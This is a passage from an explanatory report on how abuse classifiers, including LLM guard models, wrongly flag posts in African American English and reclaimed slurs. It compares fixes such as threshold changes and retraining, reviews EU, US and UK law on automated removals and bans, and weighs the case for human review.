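The effect was much larger when the team combined several collections and counted only hate speech. The false positive rate for the dialect fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the system missed 80% of hateful tweets in the dialect, up from 52%. On a test set of that size, this means roughly 15 fewer wrong flags and 13 more missed hateful tweets.

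Some of those missed tweets were probably harmless ones that the original labellers had misjudged. The researchers read 17 errors. In ten of them, the system had cleared a tweet labelled toxic, and the researchers thought five of those labels were wrong. Three others were abusive tweets that the dialect estimator had mistaken for African American English. Two of these attacked Black people, one in what looks like a mocking imitation of the dialect.

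### When a repair only lowers the scores

A false positive rate falls whenever scores go down, whether or not the classifier has become better at telling harmless posts from abuse. Suppose that dialect writers make a million posts, of which 1% are abusive. The classifier catches 80% of the abuse and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts, against 1% for other users. To close the gap, the platform subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every post in the dialect. If scores follow bell curves, the results look like this:

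| | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 19,800 | 2,000 |
| All dialect scores lowered | 9,900 | 2,850 |
| Harmless dialect posts scored like other harmless posts | 9,900 | 2,000 |

The last two rows do equally well on false positives, but lowering every score leaves 850 more abusive posts online, about 40% more than before. An audit that counted only false positives would miss this difference. People who speak a dialect often talk to others who speak it, so many of the targets of these posts probably belong to the group the repair was meant to help.

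The amended policy that Chance and Chang gave to ShieldGemma worked partly in this way, since it lowered the scores of derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. *HateModerate* (2023) measured the same trade-off for a higher threshold. On examples related to the first tier of Facebook's hate speech rules, raising Perspective's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the share of harmless examples it flagged from 65% to 43%, but raised the share of hateful examples it missed from 35% to 62%. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 31% of the harmless examples and missed 22% of the hateful ones. Switching to it from Perspective therefore reduced both kinds of error, which changing Perspective's threshold could not do.

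### Different thresholds for different dialects

Subtracting a fixed amount from one group's scores has the same effect as giving that group a higher threshold. A platform might remove posts in African American English at a score of 0.95 and other posts at 0.9. The platform doesn't need to retrain the classifier, and it can choose the threshold that makes the false positive rates equal.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, explain why their team at Facebook didn't use equal error rates as its starting point. They begin with the cost of each kind of mistake. If a missed abusive post is c times as bad as a wrongful removal, the platform does the least harm by removing posts whose probability of being abusive is above

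1 / (1 + c)

For example, if a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, c is 0.1 and the platform should remove posts that are at least 91% likely to be abusive. The formula doesn't include the author's group. A more lenient cut-off for one group therefore implies that abuse by that group matters less or that wrongly removing its posts matters more. A platform may have good reasons for either judgment, but Bakalar and colleagues argue that it should make that judgment openly.

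However, the formula uses the probability of abuse, which may differ from the classifier's score. Suppose that posts scoring 0.91 are abusive 91% of the time in white-aligned English but only 60% of the time in African American English, where the probability reaches 91% only at a score of 0.97. Applying the same 91% standard to both groups then requires a score threshold of 0.97 for African American English. So the formula supports different thresholds when a classifier scores posts in the dialect too high. This is hard to detect because a platform whose labellers misread the dialect will conclude that a score of 0.91 means the same for everyone.

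Bakalar and colleagues also object that error rates depend on posts no system would remove. If one group writes more birthday greetings than another, its false positive rate can be lower even if the classifier treats its borderline posts more harshly. Users could also exploit a requirement of equal miss rates by flooding the platform with obvious harassment that the classifier always catches. This would lower their group's miss rate and push the platform to be more lenient with the rest of their posts.

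A platform would also have to know who belongs to which group, and Bakalar and colleagues warn that inferring such traits is likely to put far more people in the wrong group. A dialect estimator avoids asking about race, but abusers who learned that the dialect had a higher threshold could imitate it by using words like "finna". Setting penalties by estimated race might also break discrimination law, and a rule based on dialect could be challenged on the same grounds if dialect acts as a stand-in for race.

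A platform can avoid classifying authors by letting readers choose their own thresholds. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) set a separate Perspective threshold for each participant, and average accuracy in predicting their judgements rose by 86%, to 0.68. Separate thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy by between 0% and 20.6%, so people within a group differ considerably. This method suits a filter that hides posts from one person, but it doesn't help a platform decide whether to delete a post for everyone.

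### Information about the speaker

Changing the labels or thresholds can't separate two identical posts, one friendly and one hostile. To tell them apart, the classifier needs information about the speaker or the conversation. But even the speaker's identity doesn't provide a simple rule. Chance and colleagues found that the speaker's group membership influenced annotators' decisions more for some slurs than for others.

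MultiPRIDE, a competition for systems that detect reclaimed slurs, had one track that used only the text and another that added information from the author's profile (*Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, 2026). In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to predict whether a writer belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and fed what it had learned into a second model that detected reclaimed slurs. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combined system was statistically no better than a strong model without this step. Speaker context may still help, since the system only had an estimate of who the speaker was.

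Telling a language model the writer's dialect may also make it more biased. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated writers for traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the ratings were more biased when the prompt named the dialect. Okpala and Cheng saw a similar effect on abuse labels.

To excuse a gay user's joke, the platform would need to know or guess that the user is gay, which would pose a serious privacy risk. A leaked database of such guesses could expose people to their families or, in some countries, to the police, and wrong guesses would also harm people. Yee and colleagues warn that inferring demographic traits can also be an affront to people's dignity and reinforce stereotypes. Information about the conversation is less sensitive. A platform already knows whether two people follow each other and have exchanged messages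 for years, and it could use that as a sign of friendship. But stalkers and former partners may have the same history with their targets.

### Which repairs hold up

The evidence is strongest for adding harmless examples or better data. Bakalar and colleagues say these fairness measures have had the most practical success, citing Jigsaw's work on words such as "gay". They are sceptical of changing the training procedure, because this usually leaves the cause of the unfairness, such as missing data, in place. Facebook, where they worked, had an interest in rejecting fairness rules that would have constrained it, but tests of adversarial training give little reason to disagree with them.

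Among the newer methods, the one in *Side-by-side Comparison* is well designed. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to give tweets in African American English the same scores it had given their standard English versions. This reduced bias on five traits, including intelligence and calmness, while changing the prompt gave inconsistent results. In abuse detection, such training should in principle keep a threat's score high and lower only the scores that the dialect had inflated. But the researchers tested it on judgements of character, not on abuse detection.

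The test itself also accounts for part of some gaps between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined GLM, a Chinese language model, which flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the group changed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 original mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. A developer could therefore appear to repair a classifier by choosing a different test, but the errors on reclaimed slurs are real. Differences between groups in how much hate the models missed persisted when the sentences were matched.

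False positives for African American English fell by two to three points when Xia and colleagues trained on the Founta collection. They fell by a similar amount in Halevy's hate speech test, but much more hate got through. The bias against identity words has shrunk on test sentences, and larger guard models produce fewer false positives and miss less hate on HateCheck, though nobody has shown that this extends to dialects of English.

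Twitter's experiment comes closest to a live test because it used the company's own model and recent tweets. But Yee and colleagues don't say whether Twitter deployed the repaired model. Twitter used the model only to limit a tweet's reach, so a successful repair would not have affected removals or bans.

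## What does the law require of automated removals and bans?

No general rule in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom stops a platform from removing a harmless post on a classifier's decision alone. EU law gives the author a right to a statement of reasons and a right to complain, and it bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. It may also restrict fully automated bans. In the United States, a wrongly banned user has almost no legal recourse. British rules mostly concern how platforms find and remove illegal content. None of the three legal systems requires platforms to publish error rates by dialect or race.

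### A misread caption in the EU

The Digital Services Act protects users in the EU wherever the platform is based, so it does little for most speakers of African American English, who live in the United States. But suppose the woman who captioned her sister's video "She be killing it every damn time, I'm dead" lives in Berlin, and TikTok's software has removed the video as harassment.

She can't object just because nobody looked at the video first. According to the preamble of the Act's final text (Council of the EU, 2022), platforms may remove posts "exclusively by automated means" if they explain the decision.

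She has a better argument under Article 14. It requires platforms to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their terms, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, and the preamble adds that they should not discriminate. She could argue that a system that treats ordinary grammar as harassment isn't objective. But Article 14 sets no maximum error rate, and TikTok could reply that every system makes mistakes and that it corrects them on appeal. The preamble is stricter about the tools platforms use when they voluntarily search for illegal content, which should "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". That wouldn't help her much, because TikTok removed her video under its own terms.

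Under Article 17, TikTok must give her a statement of reasons that includes the facts it relied on, the rule she supposedly broke, any use of software to find the post or make the decision, and the ways she can contest it. It doesn't have to disclose the score, the threshold or which words raised the score. She would learn that software was involved, but not that "killing" or "dead" had raised her score, so she might never suspect that her dialect mattered.

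Even a full citation of the rule may not explain the decision. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026), a study of Facebook's hate speech policy, argues that language models in effect apply vast numbers of tiny unwritten rules, while users see only the published ones. The argument is mainly legal theory, but it fits Chance and Chang's finding that Llama Guard 3 applied its "hate" category to friendly uses of slurs, which the written definition doesn't cover.

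Article 20 is the provision most likely to get the video back. She has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can also complain about bans, lost earnings and reduced visibility. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means".

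It's unclear how much human attention the EU's Digital Services Act requires for appeals. The preamble mentions human review, but a platform might let software recommend an outcome and have a moderator approve hundreds of recommendations an hour. The Act doesn't define "qualified" staff as people who know the user's dialect. Article 20 helps only users who complain, and access to appeals may be unequal. A user who loses can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions don't bind the platform, or to court.

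### Error rates by language, but not by dialect

Under Article 15, all but the smaller companies must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report every six months and, under Article 42, give these indicators for each official language of the EU's member states.

English is one of those languages, and a single figure for it can hide a large gap between dialects. Suppose that 2% of harmless English posts in the EU are in African American English, and that a classifier wrongly flags 5% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 1.08%, barely above the rate for the other posts. The Act requires no separate figure for Arabic, because it isn't an official language of any member state. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in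 Hebrew, but an EU report doesn't have to show whether Arabic speakers in Europe have the same problem.

The duty to assess risks, in Article 34, comes closer. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the largest platforms must examine the actual or foreseeable negative effects of their services on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and freedom of expression. They must consider their moderation systems and any regional or linguistic aspects. A classifier that errs twice as often on one dialect falls within this wording, even if no one intended the result. A planned change to account rules, like the one Facebook's researchers studied in 2019, arguably does too.

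However, each platform assesses itself and chooses its own method, and Article 34 doesn't specify a test for dialect. An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance every year. The platform must publish the assessment, though it may leave out confidential information, and must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The woman in Berlin wouldn't get her video back just because the assessment was poor.

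Article 40 could produce better evidence by giving researchers access to platform data to study these risks. Researchers can apply if they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests. In principle, they could ask for a sample of removed posts and of posts that stayed up, and have speakers of the dialect label both. But a platform may ask the authorities to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would significantly weaken its security or the protection of its trade secrets. A platform could say that it has never recorded users' race, though researchers could still estimate dialect from the posts. It could also cite security or trade secrets to protect its thresholds. Regulators have a stronger power, since they can require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms.

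EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), as in force.

### Fully automated bans and data protection

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account that provides someone's income may well meet that test, though having a caption removed probably doesn't.

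A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

A platform that bans users automatically would probably argue that enforcing its terms is part of its contract with them. The dispute would then be about whether automation is *necessary*. With billions of posts to check, a platform can reasonably argue that people couldn't do the work. That argument is weaker for bans, because there are far fewer of them and a person could review the account first. If the contract exception applies, the user gets little more than Article 20 of the Digital Services Act already provides. If it doesn't, the platform has broken the law by imposing the ban without human involvement,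 and a later appeal doesn't change that.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise text among the member states had dropped the change.

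The member states then agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the package was going into three-way talks between the Council, Parliament and Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until they adopt a final text.

### Why a banned American has little recourse

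Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Judges have applied this protection to removing posts as well as to leaving them up. The law also protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable.

The First Amendment also works against the user. It restrains the government, so a private company can't violate it by closing an account, and it protects the company's own editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it applies its content rules to decide what appears in a feed. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that still holds if a platform simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the model determines what is hateful.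 If it doesn't, platforms would have a weaker constitutional defence for automated enforcement, but they would still have Section 230.

Cooley's *Litigator of the Week* (2025), from the law firm that defended Google and YouTube, quotes a magistrate judge who found claims over "blackout challenge" videos largely barred by Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge treated how closely automated reporting tools matched human reviewers as part of the companies' moderation decisions. If other courts apply this reasoning to removals, a user could prove that a classifier disagrees with human reviewers mainly on posts in one dialect and still lose. But this was one judge's ruling in a case about harmful videos, not wrongful bans.

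Suing for breach of contract is also difficult. *Ninth Circuit Rejects Another Lawsuit Over Account Termination*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a federal appeals court found in 2024 that YouTube hadn't broken its terms by closing the account of Mercola, a company. A YouTuber named Hall, who said that YouTube had suspended his channel on false grounds and mishandled racist attacks on him, also lost because he couldn't identify a specific promise that YouTube had broken, according to *YouTuber Loses Account Suspension Case Again* (2025) on the same blog.

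### Newman v. Google

The American case closest to the dialect problem involved a specific promise. In June 2020, Black and Hispanic creators sued YouTube and Google, alleging that YouTube's algorithm restricted their videos but not similar videos by white users.

Judge Lucy Koh dismissed an amended version of their complaint in 2021 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown intentional discrimination, as they had to under Section 1981, a federal law on racial equality in contracts. *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes part of her reasoning. Many of the plaintiffs' videos were still available and able to earn money. If race had been the motive, she would have expected most to be unavailable. By that reasoning, a biased classifier would seldom look like discrimination. If it wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless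 posts and 1% of everyone else's, 98% of that group's harmless posts stay up.

Koh dismissed the YouTube creators' discrimination suit without ruling on Section 230, according to Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators’ Race-Based Discrimination Suit*. A later order, available on Docket Alarm, also put off the "difficult questions" about the company's affirmative defence.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California ended the suit on 17 August 2023 with its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint*. By then the suit rested mainly on a sentence in YouTube's Community Guidelines saying that the company applied its rules "to everyone equally". Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that this could be an enforceable promise, but found that the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged a breach.

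The plaintiffs' main evidence was a comparison of 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones by supposedly white users, 26 of which came from large corporations. Many of the paired videos had little in common, such as one about the casting of *The Little Mermaid* and one of a man playing a holiday-themed video game. A few pairs, such as the boxing videos, were more alike, but YouTube had restricted the plaintiffs' videos in those pairs before it added the promise in late 2021.

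Chhabria thought it plausible in general that the algorithm could discriminate by race. But he wrote that YouTube's promise "is not that its algorithm is infallible", only that it won't treat people differently because of their identity. A classifier that misreads a dialect, without any information about the author's race, might well not break that promise.

One of his examples shows how hard it can be to separate error from discrimination. A plaintiff's Donald Trump makeup tutorial included jokes about the Ku Klux Klan, probably to mock white supremacists, and Chhabria considered the jokes an obvious explanation for the restriction. That explanation doesn't involve the creator's race, but HateCheck found that classifiers often flag sentences that quote hateful statements to condemn them, and targets of racism have more reason to write about it.

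In his blog post *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, Eric Goldman reads the order as giving no weight to site-wide statistics, and wonders whether anyone could plead such a case without direct proof of individual discriminatory decisions. The order seems slightly more open than that, because Chhabria wrote that background evidence could strengthen an inference of discrimination if the plaintiffs' own videos had already raised one. A future plaintiff would therefore need well-matched examples first, and site-wide figures would then help. But the platform has those figures, and plaintiffs usually get access to internal records only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

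### What Britain requires of detection software

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice that recommend how to do this, and a platform that follows them counts as complying. Before recommending scanning technology in a code, Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. This is one of the few mentions of bias in these laws, but the duty falls on Ofcom and gives a wrongly banned user no claim against the platform.

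Ofcom's measures so far mostly avoid the dialect problem. Wired-Gov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 Ofcom consulted on asking companies to assess whether accurate and effective tools exist for detecting illegal and harmful content. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends a narrower set of tools for certain services: software that finds new images of child sexual abuse, and hash matching against child abuse and terrorist content. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so the uploader's dialect makes no difference.

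Ofcom's announcement doesn't mention bias. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology that can detect a broader range of harms. If these include illegal hate speech or harassment, the evidence on dialect and reclaimed slurs will matter much more, especially since Ofcom also wants platforms to impose sanctions on UK users who share illegal content.

Ofcom can also require platforms to use accredited technology, but only against terrorism and child sexual abuse content (Ofcom, *Consultation*, 2024). In May 2026, it advised the government on minimum standards of accuracy, which a minister must approve before Ofcom can use this power. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom preferred accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. The choice could matter to Arabic speakers, since Facebook's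 leaked figures suggest that most of the Arabic posts it flagged as terrorist content were harmless. A standard for average accuracy could allow the same errors unless auditors check each language and dialect.

### Pressure to remove posts quickly

Other rules give platforms a reason to remove first and check later. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a user's report can give a platform legal knowledge of illegal content if a diligent company could tell that the content is illegal without detailed legal analysis. A platform that then leaves the post up risks losing its protection from liability. The Act also gives priority to reports from officially approved organisations, and lists fast removal, "in particular in respect of illegal hate speech", among the measures the largest platforms can take to reduce risks. A separate EU regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour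 to comply with an official removal order.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report from the person shown that they did not consent to publication. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* lists a planned British consultation on similar duties. The EU's provisions on hate speech and terrorism could affect speakers of African American English and Arabic, whereas the image rules have little to do with dialect.

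Such pressure raises c, the weight given to a missed abusive post relative to a wrongful removal, in the formula from Bakalar and colleagues. If the risk of fines and lawsuits raises c from 0.1 to 1, the cut-off for removal falls from a 91% probability of abuse to 50%. The platform would remove more abuse, but also many more harmless posts, including some that its classifier scores too high because of their dialect.

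The Digital Services Act is meant to limit this effect. It requires platforms to handle reports diligently and objectively, and to consider fundamental rights when they choose measures against risks. But one illegal post left up can cause a public scandal, while a wrongly removed caption usually affects one person, who may not complain.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

In American law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens one group more than another. For example, a platform might remove every post that its classifier scores above 0.9. That rule has a disparate impact if it removes 2% of harmless posts by dialect writers and 1% of other people's. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, for example by setting a lower removal threshold for Black users.

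Under the disparate impact doctrine in US employment law, an employer whose hiring test screens out many more Black applicants may have to show that the test is relevant to the job, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The creators in *Newman* had no equivalent claim, since Section 1981 requires intent and Chhabria read YouTube's promise as a ban on treating people differently because of their identity.

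European law calls the same idea indirect discrimination. A 2000 EU directive on racial equality forbids it in services available to the public, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The woman in Berlin could try to bring a claim under national law based on this directive. She would have to persuade a court that a free social network is such a service. She would also have to show that penalising the dialect particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic origin, although many African Americans don't speak it and some other people do. TikTok would argue that stopping harassment is a legitimate aim. The case might then depend on whether sending doubtful posts to a moderator would achieve that aim with less harm.

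The directive covers race and ethnic origin but not sexual orientation, so it wouldn't help a gay man whose post was removed over a reclaimed slur. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers both race and sexual orientation in services, with a similar test.

The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must show that there was none. A published gap between the false positive rates for African American English and other English might be enough to shift the burden, which gives platforms a legal reason not to measure it.

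## Should platforms stop removing posts and accounts on a classifier's decision alone?

There is a good case for requiring a person to decide before a platform closes an account or records a strike for hate speech or harassment. The case for ending all automated removal is weaker, because abuse that stays up longer often harms the minorities whose posts classifiers wrongly remove. How far a platform should go depends largely on how many moderators it is willing to employ and whether they understand the dialects they review.

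### How far the 2019 warning reaches

Davidson and colleagues studied five Twitter datasets and considered them still valuable for research, but cautioned against using them in the field to detect abuse and "particularly to take enforcement action". They expected classifiers trained on the data to penalise African Americans more than white people. Read literally, their warning also rules out using such classifiers for triage, because triage relies on detection.

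A platform could reply that it has never used these datasets, and that the classifiers were too weak for enforcement anyway. Of the tweets that classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets labelled hate speech, crowd workers had given only about a third the same label. Companies have much more data, train on their own moderators' decisions, and can choose to act only on high scores. Meta reports an overall precision of about 91%.

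The 2019 warning applies to a company's system only if the company's data have similar flaws, as some do. Yee and colleagues found that Twitter's way of collecting training tweets gathered too few harmless ones containing the words its classifier already associated with abuse. BSR thought that Meta's Arabic classifiers had probably learned the mistakes of reviewers who didn't know the language well enough. Newer models aren't necessarily less biased, since Davidson's team noted that more sophisticated methods could reduce the bias or make it worse. The warning gives every platform a good reason to test its system by dialect, but it isn't evidence that any particular system fails.

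### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting automated enforcement can be set out in steps:

1. The data that companies use to train abuse classifiers link minority dialects and reclaimed slurs with abuse.
2. This link survives into decisions, so platforms wrongly penalise speakers from these groups more often than others.
3. Many of these speakers are already frequent targets of abuse.
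4. The errors are hard to detect, and hard for the people affected to reverse.
5. Platforms should therefore not let classifiers penalise speakers until someone has shown that the gap is closed.

There is plenty of evidence of bias in the training datasets that outsiders can inspect, but less evidence that this bias affects platforms' decisions. Facebook's unpublished 2019 study of Instagram accounts found a large gap in account removals, but it didn't separate the classifier's errors from other causes. Some platforms say they don't leave the hardest cases to software. TikTok lists hate speech and harassment among the subjects that need human judgement. If that is how its system works in practice, biased scores on those subjects mostly lead to human review rather than automatic removal.

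Davidson and colleagues explained why it matters who bears a classifier's errors. A system that mistakes a targeted minority's speech for abuse may punish the victims of abuse, and one that misses abuse against the same people leaves the perpetrators unpunished. The claim applies to groups, since many people whose speech a classifier misreads have never been harassed.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision about a closed account, drew more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said that they didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, or that it had rejected their appeals within moments. Most people who are satisfied with Meta's appeals presumably didn't comment, so the comments can't show how common the problem is. But they are consistent with the evidence that users often receive reasons too vague to reveal a mistake about dialect.

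The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the platform should carry the burden of proof, which is fairly easy to defend because only the platform has the removed posts, the scores and the thresholds. The second is that speakers of the dialect would be better off under restricted enforcement than under current enforcement. Most of the serious objections are to this second assumption.

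### Degrees of restriction

A restriction can leave software a great deal of freedom or almost none. The table runs roughly from strict to mild.

| Restriction | What software may still do without a person |
|---|---|
| Triage only | Choose which posts moderators review |
| Release after a published audit | Enforce the rules only in dialects and languages where it has passed |
| No automated account bans | Remove posts and record strikes |
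| Human review before the final strike | Remove posts, record earlier strikes, and ban accounts for a single very serious violation |
| Lighter actions at lower confidence | Remove posts and ban accounts at high scores, but only hide, label or limit posts at lower ones |

Platforms have tried something close to the milder options. When the pandemic sent moderators home in 2020, YouTube said it would issue strikes only where it had "high confidence" that a video broke its rules, and Twitter said it would use only temporary suspensions. York and McSherry (2020) credited both companies for this in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, several companies also said automated removals wouldn't count against a user's record. So platforms can remove a post without punishing its author, and some were willing to do so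 when they had unusually few moderators at work.

Human review before the final strike takes little work, because few users get that far, but how many wrongful bans it prevents depends on which posts the reviewer reads. In the earlier example, a user writes 200 harmless posts a year in a dialect, gets a wrong strike for 0.4% of them, and loses the account after three strikes, so the chance of a wrongful ban is 4.7% a year. If reviewers recognise half of the mistakes they look at, checking only the latest post each time the user reaches three strikes lowers that chance to about 2.6%. Checking all three posts lowers it to about 0.8%, because it has the same effect as halving the classifier's rate of wrong strikes.

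Prohibiting automated account closures goes further, because it also covers accounts that a platform closes after a single violation. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content although they had never posted any. The Board considers human review of doubtful cases especially important for such bans, where an automated error harms the user far more than a wrongly removed post or a mistaken strike.

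Lighter penalties reduce the damage of each mistake. The Board found that Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. The only restriction it applies before a permanent ban is blocking live broadcasts, which are only open to users with more than 1,000 followers. The Board suggested penalties in between, such as making an account read-only for a set period. A user whose dialect the software misread would then lose a few weeks of posting but keep the account. Limiting a post's reach is a worse choice unless the platform tells the author, because people can't appeal a penalty they don't know about.

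### EFF, ECNL and the Oversight Board

In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked platforms to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review once the pandemic eased. It also called for clear notices, simple appeals, and data on how many posts and accounts each company removed and why. It was mainly concerned that emergency measures tend to stay in place after the emergency ends.

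By July 2026, EFF had accepted automation as a permanent part of how platforms govern speech. In the first of two articles called *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry say the remaining question is under what conditions companies should use it. They also concede that it can spare moderators from disturbing material and might become more accurate.

The second article makes eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. EFF wants automated tools to help moderators rather than replace them, regular audits for bias, and human decisions on appeals. It also asks lawmakers not to pass laws that in effect require automated moderation. The article relies on the Santa Clara Principles, standards that civil society groups drew up for platforms. They say a company should use automation to remove posts or suspend accounts only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the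 automation's quality and accuracy. No one has defined "sufficiently", so a company can meet the standard by declaring itself confident.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civil liberties, takes a stricter position on language models. Its study *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) recommends that platforms use them to sort simple cases, summarise trends or offer moderators a second opinion, "leaving final decisions to people". Wisniak also wants the law to require human oversight and accessible appeals. This is close to using the models only for triage, although "human oversight" could include a person checking a sample of decisions afterwards.

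ECNL objects to automated appeals because, according to Wisniak, using software to decide an appeal against a decision made by software could create a loop. The Oversight Board similarly says of account bans that running a case through the same automated process with the same inputs isn't an effective appeal. Both would let software help with appeals, but the Board would have it take account of the user's written explanation, and ECNL would limit it to sorting cases.

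The Oversight Board is the most favourable to automation of the three. Meta set it up and funds it, though the Board often rules against the company. When Meta announced its new AI enforcement systems in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They did so on condition that Meta regularly audit the systems' actual performance, publish the results of its tests across cultures and conflict zones, and submit to independent oversight.

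The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on 1 October 2026, opened a wider study that will lead to guidance for all companies. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, and asked the public how platforms should send cases to human reviewers and test and audit the models. The Board, EFF and ECNL have not yet proposed a limit on errors or on the gap in errors between groups.

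### Could moderators handle the volume?

Platforms receive far too many posts for people to read them all, but if human review were required before removal, people would need to read only the posts that software would otherwise remove. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 98 million uploads in the EU without human review. Spending 30 seconds checking each one first would have taken about 816,000 hours, or roughly 800 people working 1,000 hours each over the six months. TikTok has cut about 2,600 moderators for the region since October 2024.

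The result depends heavily on the assumed 30 seconds. At two minutes each, TikTok would need about 3,300 more moderators, which would nearly double its present staff. But the 98 million cover all kinds of violations, including spam and nudity, so a restriction limited to hate speech and harassment would need far fewer people. For a company of TikTok's size, then, reviewing this volume is largely a question of money. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) lists cutting costs among the industry's reasons for moving to AI and laying off moderators.

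The cost of human review is a reasonable concern, especially for small platforms that can't hire hundreds of moderators. They would find it easier to restrict automated bans than automated removals, because there are far fewer bans. Even a platform with plenty of moderators may have only a handful who understand the dialect in question, so it would have to recruit more people who do.

### Severe harm and missed abuse

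Speed matters most for credible threats, and slow review had serious consequences in an Oversight Board case about an account ban. In 2025, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review either post promptly. It closed the account only after she complained to employees she knew and they escalated her complaints twice. The Board upheld the ban but criticised the delay, and noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

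A rule that software may never act alone could make such delays more common. But the case is weak evidence for automation, because Meta's existing systems hadn't dealt with two images that the Board considered clear threats. Software can also hide a possible threat at once without penalizing its author, and a moderator can decide within hours whether to remove the post and record a strike. The caption "She be killing it every damn time, I'm dead" might disappear for an afternoon, but its author would keep a clean record. Hiding a post for even a few hours does harm when it is urgent, such as one about a protest that is under way.

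The hardest objection to answer is that weaker enforcement would leave more abuse online, much of it aimed at the same minorities. In the earlier example, two groups each write a million posts, and the classifier flags 16,000 abusive posts and 29,700 harmless ones. Under triage, moderators would have to read all 45,700. If they had time for only 20,000, picked them at random and made no mistakes, they would remove about 7,000 abusive posts and leave up about 9,000 that automated removal would have caught. They would also leave up all 29,700 harmless posts, which automated removal would have taken down.

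With these numbers, triage does less harm unless a missed abusive post is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful removal. Missing a threat of violence surely is that bad, but many people would say that missing a mild insult is not. This is a reason to restrict automation by type of violation and let software keep acting on the most dangerous posts. A platform that reviewed the posts with the highest scores first would catch more than 7,000 abusive posts with the same staff.

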